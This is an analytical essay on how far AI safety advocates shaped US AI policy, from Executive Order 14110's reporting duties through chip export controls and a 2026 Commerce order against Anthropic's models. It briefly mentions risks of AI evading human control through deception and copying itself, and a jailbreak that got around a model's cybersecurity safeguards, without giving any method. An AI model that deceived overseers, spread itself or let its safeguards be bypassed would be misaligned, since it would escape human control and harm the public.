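### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Much of it was about workers, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection. Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models" to report information.

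The order defined these as models trained on broad data that had at least tens of billions of parameters, could be used in many contexts, and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such risks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, who owned the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

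Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A single chip at the 2022 export limit, running constantly at 300 trillion operations per second, would need more than 10,000 years to do that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That would take about 333,000 chips running at the 2022 limit. At full speed, such a cluster would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which a training run became reportable. Real training runs achieve only part of the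 theoretical speed, so the threshold covered clusters that could complete a reportable run within several weeks.

None of this required permission to train or release a model. The government would merely know more.

The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyber attacks. The rules would use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and a very large cluster. Saif Khan had proposed checks on such customers in January 2021. That same month, on his last full day in office, Trump had signed an order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, and Biden's order built on it. Biden justified the cloud reports by the same continuing cyber emergency in his message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*. A rule of this kind could easily have come about without safety advocates.

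The reporting requirement for American developers has no comparable precedent in the chip restrictions. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI models, so he had to use existing powers, and several of the most useful ones were for defence and emergencies. An administration worried mainly about consumers might also have ended up justifying mandatory reports on national security grounds. The legal basis is therefore weak evidence of who wanted the requirement.

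The required tests are better evidence of what motivated section 4. Agencies that deal with weapons and cyber attacks would want to know whether a chatbot made either easier, even if nobody in government believed an AI system could escape human control. But companies also had to report any results on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", meaning whether a model could copy itself and spread. China hawks had no obvious use for that information about an American model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order had a 0.4 chance of including such language if people worried about loss of control had shaped section 4, and a 0.05 chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio would be 8, or about 9 decibels on Fairfield and Charman's scale. That is fairly strong evidence that safety concerns influenced the text, though it doesn't identify who raised them.

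### What RAND contributed

AI safety advocates may have influenced policy through the RAND Corporation. Jason Matheny became its head after leaving the White House in 2022, and Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him there, became a senior information scientist at RAND. According to Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. The money came too late to affect the October 2022 export control rule but could have affected the October 2023 executive order on AI.

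On 19 April Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Under licensing, companies would have needed permission to work on advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because the plan wasn't final. Biden's order contained nothing like licensing, so even if RAND had a large influence on the order, it didn't get the strictest measure its staff had promoted that spring.

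Politico reported in December that RAND had helped write the order. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), the reporter, Brendan Bordelon, told a colleague that he didn't think it was necessarily unusual for White House officials to join a think tank that still worked closely with the government. He was more concerned about their links to effective altruism and to Open Philanthropy's money, which he thought made other experts reluctant to question the focus on existential risk. RAND has always said that its funders don't influence its recommendations.

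Senator Ted Cruz, a hostile source, summarised Politico's report in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to his summary, Politico found that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz treated as an attempt to downplay it.

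An AI researcher told Politico that being the "initial recommender for key provisions" made RAND an "influence operation", according to Liberty Nation, a partisan news site. The researcher considered it only technical assistance when a think tank helps the White House write up its own priorities. "Influence operation" is a loaded term, but the distinction is useful for assigning credit. If officials had already chosen a reporting requirement and asked RAND for wording, RAND affected its design. If RAND proposed the requirement and officials accepted it, RAND may have affected whether there was one at all.

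Cruz also wrote that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. This match is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If he had been helping with the drafts, he could have recommended measures he already knew were in them. The recommendations would be much better evidence if a dated copy existed from before the White House began drafting the order.

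RAND's influence on the rules about weights is also doubtful. Shortly before the order, its researchers were studying how to protect weights from theft. But Sella Nevo, who led the RAND centre that did this work, told VentureBeat that neither he nor the centre was directly involved in the order or aware of it. He pointed out that AI companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House to protect their weights, months before his team's report. He had an interest in rebutting the Politico story, but anyone can check the dates. His denial covers only him and his small centre, not Alstott or Matheny.

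Matheny himself claimed more. The Washington Examiner reports that he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. If he had the action's date right, he was speaking the week the new chip rule appeared in the Federal Register, so he probably meant that rule rather than the 2022 one.

An organisation's claim to its own staff is somewhat better evidence than a press release or a report to donors, because it isn't aimed at potential donors. But a chief executive also wants employees to think their work matters, and Matheny had particular reason to, as some RAND staff were uneasy about its work on AI and its funding. "Informed" is also a very weak verb, since it would be accurate even if an official read a RAND paper and then did what they already planned to do. Suppose, again with invented numbers,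 that Matheny had a 0.8 chance of saying this if RAND had changed the policies and a 0.5 chance if officials had only read its work. The ratio would be 1.6, or about 2 decibels.

His claim about the executive order is credible mainly because Politico found written drafts and RAND's spokesperson confirmed some involvement. His claim about export controls has no similar support. BIS credited its technical committees with the work on the thresholds, and the tightening was coming anyway. RAND may have supplied useful analysis of how Chinese firms could get around the old limit, but that wouldn't make it responsible for the new one.

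### Groups that arrived in 2023

Several other organisations started too late to have influenced the 2022 rule. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported on 20 October that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in recent months, most with links to effective altruism. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute launched in August, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began publishing in late September. Americans for Responsible Innovation was still advertising jobs. The Center for AI Safety, an existing group that Open Philanthropy funded, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

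Some of these groups wanted tighter chip controls, and others wanted limits on advanced models. They had very little time to affect the chip rule or the executive order, which both came out that month. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute said it had already met two dozen members of Congress, but neither measure needed a vote in Congress. The new groups had over a year to make their case before the measures of October 2024 and January 2025, so they could have influenced those.

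Their late arrival doesn't rule out earlier influence by others. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET since 2019 and a researcher at CNAS since 2020. In 2022 it also gave $2.7 million for work on AI governance to Rethink Priorities, the parent organisation of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Counting only new think tanks would therefore underestimate how long safety advocates had been active.

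### ChatGPT, companies, allies and officials

ChatGPT probably explains why the White House issued a large order on AI in 2023. Matsakis called AI regulation one of the hottest topics in Congress since ChatGPT's release. But the public's complaints about AI included bias, misinformation and copyright infringement, and researchers such as Deborah Raji, at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that attention to existential danger was distracting lawmakers from these problems. Public alarm alone might have produced an order entirely about these harms, and it doesn't explain the interest in self-replicating models.

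Companies had more specific wishes, but they disagreed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Critics thought that rules on advanced models would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that such rules would burden those companies most and leave smaller ones free. This is fairly convincing for a reporting duty that begins at 10^26 operations, because a small start-up couldn't afford to reach the threshold. Company influence is easier to see in the rules on weights. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model wants to stop thieves from copying it, whatever it thinks about existential risk, and the companies had accepted the principle of protecting weights before the order.

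Companies and safety advocates are hard to separate. In May 2023, some people at the leading firms signed a letter organised by the Center for AI Safety that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI". If a safety-minded executive persuaded the White House to ask about self-replication, that counts as both company lobbying and safety advocacy.

Pressure from allied governments is also hard to separate from the influence of safety advocates. Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety when Biden signed the order, and Vice President Kamala Harris attended on 2 November, three days after the signing. The administration may have timed the order so that she would have something to announce. But Politico reported that researchers with links to effective altruism largely dominated British work on advanced AI, so British pressure may have been another way safety advocates influenced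 Washington.

Officials already in office, such as Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired from CSET, may have wanted the reporting requirement before RAND sent a draft. Buchanan may have asked his former colleagues for help with something he had already decided to do. If so, RAND deserves less credit and the earlier movement of staff deserves more.

How much advocates added to the order therefore depends on which of them we imagine removing. Without RAND and the new think tanks, there was perhaps an even chance that the government would have required reports on the most advanced models by January 2025, because the officials, the companies and the British would still have been involved. If nobody in any of these groups had worried about severe AI risk, the chance was more like one in five, and tests for self-replication would have been very unlikely. These estimates are rough, but the difference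 between them is probably real.

Later events give some support to the idea that security agencies would eventually have wanted oversight of models anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2026 order by President Trump, who had repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office. The new order aims to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models for national security, and some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's. Because a Republican president issued it after repealing the Democratic version, it suggests that demand for oversight isn't confined to one set of officials. But the 2026 order is weak evidence about 2023, because AI systems had become far more capable by then and safety advocates had been making their case for several more years.

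### The national security memorandum of October 2024

Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Much of it aimed to get defence and intelligence agencies to use advanced AI faster, under rules meant to keep its use safe and lawful. It also made the AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested before release, and directed other agencies to develop classified tests for nuclear and cyber risks. The memorandum had some civilian aims too, and the White House's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, from January 2025, cites it in support of a fair and open AI market.

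The trend before 2023 would very probably have produced the part about military use. The Pentagon had been pursuing military uses of AI for a decade, and ChatGPT gave it a much more useful product to adopt.

Executive Order 14110 had already required the Energy Department to build tools for checking whether AI models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The department's nuclear specialists might have wanted such tools without prompting from safety advocates, because preventing the spread of weapons was already their job. That job less readily explains a general arrangement for testing commercial models before release. Safety advocates may have contributed more to that arrangement, but probably through the 2023 order, which had started the government's work on testing a year earlier.

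### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), changed the chip controls and added the first control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) lists security requirements for storing advanced chips as the third part of the framework.

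BIS now required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* sorts countries into three tiers. Close allies and important members of the chip supply chain, such as Japan and South Korea, could buy as many chips as they wanted. China, Russia and most other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Everyone else, including India, Israel and Singapore, faced a cap on the total processing power they could import. Buyers in these countries had to promise to keep the chips secure and not to use them for purposes such as human rights violations. Companies could apply for a licence to exceed the cap.

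The trend explains part of this. BIS had extended licence requirements to 43 more countries in 2023 to stop China from getting chips through them, but smuggling continued. CSIS cites reports of single smuggled orders worth more than $100 million. Licence requirements for more countries were therefore likely. A cap for countries such as India and Israel went considerably further, because it limited what friendly governments could build even if none of their chips reached China. China-competition advocates might want the cap to keep the largest data centres in America, while safety advocates might want it because the US government could more easily watch a small number of large data centres in allied countries. Since both groups had reasons to support the cap, it isn't evidence of which had more influence.

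The control on weights applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations. BIS exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model with published weights. Exporting the weights of the other closed models above the threshold required a licence, which wasn't available for countries in China's tier.

This rule can be read as an extension of chip denial, since stopping China from buying the chips to train a model achieves little if China can obtain the finished model. Once American models became valuable, a China hawk could have reached that conclusion without considering existential risk. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, attributed the rule to a broad process across government and expected the same motives to influence the Trump administration, though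 that administration soon dropped the rule.

The exemption for published weights also fits a concern with competition better than one with safety. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is at least as dangerous when anyone can download it, yet the rule exempted open models and relaxed its limit on closed ones whenever a better open model appeared. That makes sense if the aim was to preserve an American advantage, since withholding a model doesn't help if China can get a better one free. But there is a simpler legal explanation. American export controls generally don't cover published information, so BIS might have exempted open models even if its officials had feared them most.

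Safety advocates may have had more influence on how BIS identified the models to control. In 2019 Matheny had opposed export controls on most AI software, partly because such software was hard to define. A threshold of 10^26 operations solved much of that problem, since officials could identify a model by the compute used to train it without first agreeing on what it could do. BIS took the number from the reporting requirement in the 2023 order, the measure with the best evidence of safety advocates' involvement. Without safety advocates, there would perhaps have been a one in three chance of some control on model weights by January 2025, and BIS would have needed another way to decide which models it covered.

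## Chip controls after January 2025: White House reversals and Congress

The CSET alumni left the White House when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Rivalry with China and the Pentagon's interest in AI continued. If those two forces were enough to produce the chip controls, the controls should have stayed in place or expanded after the alumni left.

This is a rough test, because the president changed as well. Trump wanted a trade deal with Beijing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with him. Either factor could have led to looser controls even if every CSET alumnus had stayed. Leaving a rule in place is also easier than creating one, so a control's survival is only modest evidence about where it came from.

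### What the administration kept and what it changed

In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. The department was responding to complaints from the tech industry and foreign governments, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president had told the Senate that the rule left 120 countries unsure whether America would supply the AI they needed.

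BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule but left the 2022 controls in place. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS announced no change to its older licence requirements for China. It also warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US export rules, and that companies supplying chips to data centres training models for Chinese firms should watch for military uses.

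The equipment controls also stayed in place. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) credited these controls and the limits on high-bandwidth memory with preventing Chinese firms from making key components of AI chips at scale.

The administration was much less consistent about AI chips. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. By August it was letting Nvidia sell the H20 in return for a share of the revenue. The CSET alumni had already left by April, so their departure can't explain the reversal.

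The larger change concerned the H200, a much more powerful chip. In December 2025 Trump said he had agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to allow its sale to China. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which remained barred. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial.

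| Date | Change | Legal form | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Notice to the company | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule not enforced | BIS announcement | Little direct change |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for a 15 percent cut | Licences and a deal with the company | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | BIS rule | Looser |
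| June 2026 | Licence needed for two Anthropic models | Letter to the company; ended after 18 days | Tighter, briefly |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms | BIS interim rule | Tighter |

The January rule capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026), and it required buyers to screen their own customers. The cap was generous, since Lawfare, a site on national security law, put it at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese fabs were expected to make in 2026.

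Far fewer chips reached China than Washington was willing to allow. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but none had shipped by then. Buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200's product family for the quarter ending on 25 October. In November, when about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, the company said it had stopped shipping them.

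The low deliveries are therefore poor evidence that American controls held, because Beijing did much of the blocking. The licences are a better measure of what the US government wanted.

### Why the AI chip limit was the part that loosened

The administration kept the equipment controls and loosened the countrywide limit on AI chips. That limit is the control that the earlier trend explains least well, and the one on which the NSC's technology directorate probably had the most influence. The administration's choices are roughly what we would expect if the limit had depended on a few people in the White House who then left, while the equipment controls had wider support.

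However, Nvidia's lobbying could have produced the same pattern, since AI chips are its main product. The January rule followed months of lobbying by Huang, who argued that shutting American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly thought dependence on American hardware could discourage Chinese firms from developing their own chips. Janet Yellen's Treasury had made much the same argument in 2022, without success.

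A shortage of China hawks doesn't explain the change either. Marco Rubio, who had asked for stricter rules on SMIC in 2022, was Secretary of State when the administration allowed exports of both the H20 and the H200. Having hawks in senior posts wasn't enough to keep the AI chip limit intact when the president wanted to relax it, and Chhabra or Buchanan probably wouldn't have done better in the same administration.

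The H200 policy also resembles what CSET recommended before 2022, which was to deny China chipmaking machines but keep selling chips to commercial buyers under certain conditions. The resemblance is imperfect because Khan wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military, while the buyers Commerce approved included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Still, Trump's AI chip policy is closer to CSET's published advice than Biden's was, and nobody thinks CSET was behind it.

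### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule to limit this. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre it knows will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or 2,500 chips at the 2022 limit. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

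Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) calls this the administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI exports. The effort supports the view that rivalry alone produces controls. In January 2021, Khan had proposed checks on who was renting compute, but by 2026 the rental loophole was so widely known that people didn't need his paper to know about it.

BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this unusual wording suggests a split between agencies. In 2022 the Treasury had been the most vocal opponent of broad controls. Under Scott Bessent it was pushing for them, and Bessent said publicly that it had also wanted action against Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping China get restricted chips. A department's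 position can evidently reverse when its leaders and circumstances change, which weakens any counterfactual estimate for 2022 that assumes each agency would have kept its position.

The rule's timing was partly due to a scandal. Eight days earlier, Huang had acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which China has denied. Huang resigned, but Nvidia reinstated him after Trump pressed the board.

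But the plan predated the scandal, and Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The scandal probably made it easier to issue a rule that officials were already preparing, as the Taiwan crisis did in 2022. Trade talks didn't prevent the rule either, although Trump was due to meet Xi three days later, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

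### The order against Anthropic's Fable 5

The Trump administration also applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

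National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export-control powers on a particular frontier model. Commerce ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. It cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, as Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that would let Fable 5 do cybersecurity work the company had blocked. It called the jailbreak narrow and the order disproportionate. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the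 company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

An administration without the CSET alumni had therefore used a stronger power over a model than Biden did. Biden's 2023 order only required companies to report, and BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. This suggests that once a model is good enough at hacking, security officials will want to control it even if none of them came from a safety-funded organisation. The new order's scope also fits security officials' usual concerns. It targeted foreigners and would have let Americans keep using a model with the same faulty safeguards, which makes little sense if the worry was that the model might get out of control.

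Still, the order may have been partly about Anthropic. The company had been in a dispute with the administration for months, and the Pentagon had listed it as a supply-chain risk in March, as The Nation's *US orders Anthropic to halt foreign access to top AI models* notes. To use invented numbers, if the government had a 0.3 chance of issuing such an order when officials generally wanted this power over dangerous models, and a 0.15 chance when they were mainly angry with one company, the order would favor the first explanation by a ratio of only 2, or 3 decibels on Fairfield and Charman's scale. A similar order against a company on good terms with the White House would be much better evidence that officials generally wanted this power.

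Safety advocates had also influenced the situation from outside government. The order seems to have been a response to the failure of a safeguard that Anthropic had added because it was worried about misuse. Without such advocates, companies might have released similar models with fewer restrictions, and officials might have reacted sooner, later or not at all.

### Horizon's fellows and the GAIN AI Act

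Congress had a new source of staff funded by AI safety donors, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. According to the Washington Examiner, it started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. One of its co-founders and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on its advisory board.

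Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. According to its own profiles, one fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, worked on "supporting export controls" and another, at BIS, studied whether the controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to continue working in government. The BIS placement suggests that the departure of a few senior officials in 2025 may not have removed everyone with safety funding from the executive branch.

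The most disputed case involves Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican whose office hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final bill that December.

Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Its silence is almost no evidence either way, since congressional offices ignore awkward questions from reporters whether or not they have something to hide. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". A person close to the institute said the fellows disagreed about export controls and that some were sceptical of effective altruism.

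Horizon's reply fairly answers the charge that it gives fellows instructions. But a senator can decide to do something about chips and let the fellow work out what to do, just as an official can with a former think tank analyst. Banks had served on the House's China committee before he entered the Senate, so he hardly needed a fellow to make him care about Chinese technology. The fellow could more plausibly have affected the bill's design.

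The bill's design isn't clear evidence of safety advocates' influence. Putting American buyers first is an economic nationalist idea, though it would also have reduced the number of chips available to China. BIS used a similar idea a month after the bill failed. Companies seeking a licence to sell the H200 had to show that the sales would not reduce production capacity for American customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The administration may have taken this requirement from the bill, or it may have anticipated the most obvious complaint about selling scarce chips to China.

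### The chip bills of 2026

Congress reacted quickly to the H200 decision. On 21 January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review AI chip exports the way it reviews arms sales, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) report. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

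Horizon can't account for a majority of that size. Even if each of its 15 congressional fellows had worked for a different member of that committee, and all those members had voted yes, the other 27 yes votes would have come from members without a fellow. Fellows and advocates could still have influenced which bill the committee voted on, or its contents.

Banks got his version of the Overwatch Act into the Senate's next defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that two other bills were set to join it. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their AI processors end up, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China.

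In early December 2026, Congress was still negotiating the final text, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. The latest version of the Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He wants such measures to pass, so his estimate may be optimistic.

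Congress would probably have been stricter than Trump even without any safety-funded fellows, because its members weren't negotiating a trade deal with Xi and many had wanted tougher controls for years. The difference between the two branches therefore doesn't by itself show that policy loosened because safety-funded staff had left the White House, or tightened because they remained in Congress.

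In their letters of 2021 and 2022, however, the leading Republican hawks didn't ask for a ban on selling American AI chips to all of China. In 2026 almost an entire committee voted to write such a ban into law for the best chips. ChatGPT and the growth of Chinese AI probably explain much of that change, but the 2022 rule had also made a countrywide ban existing policy, so members could defend it when the president began relaxing it. If the rule helped create its own supporters, the CSET alumni who worked on it may have kept influencing policy after they left office, and a test that removes only the people will miss that influence.
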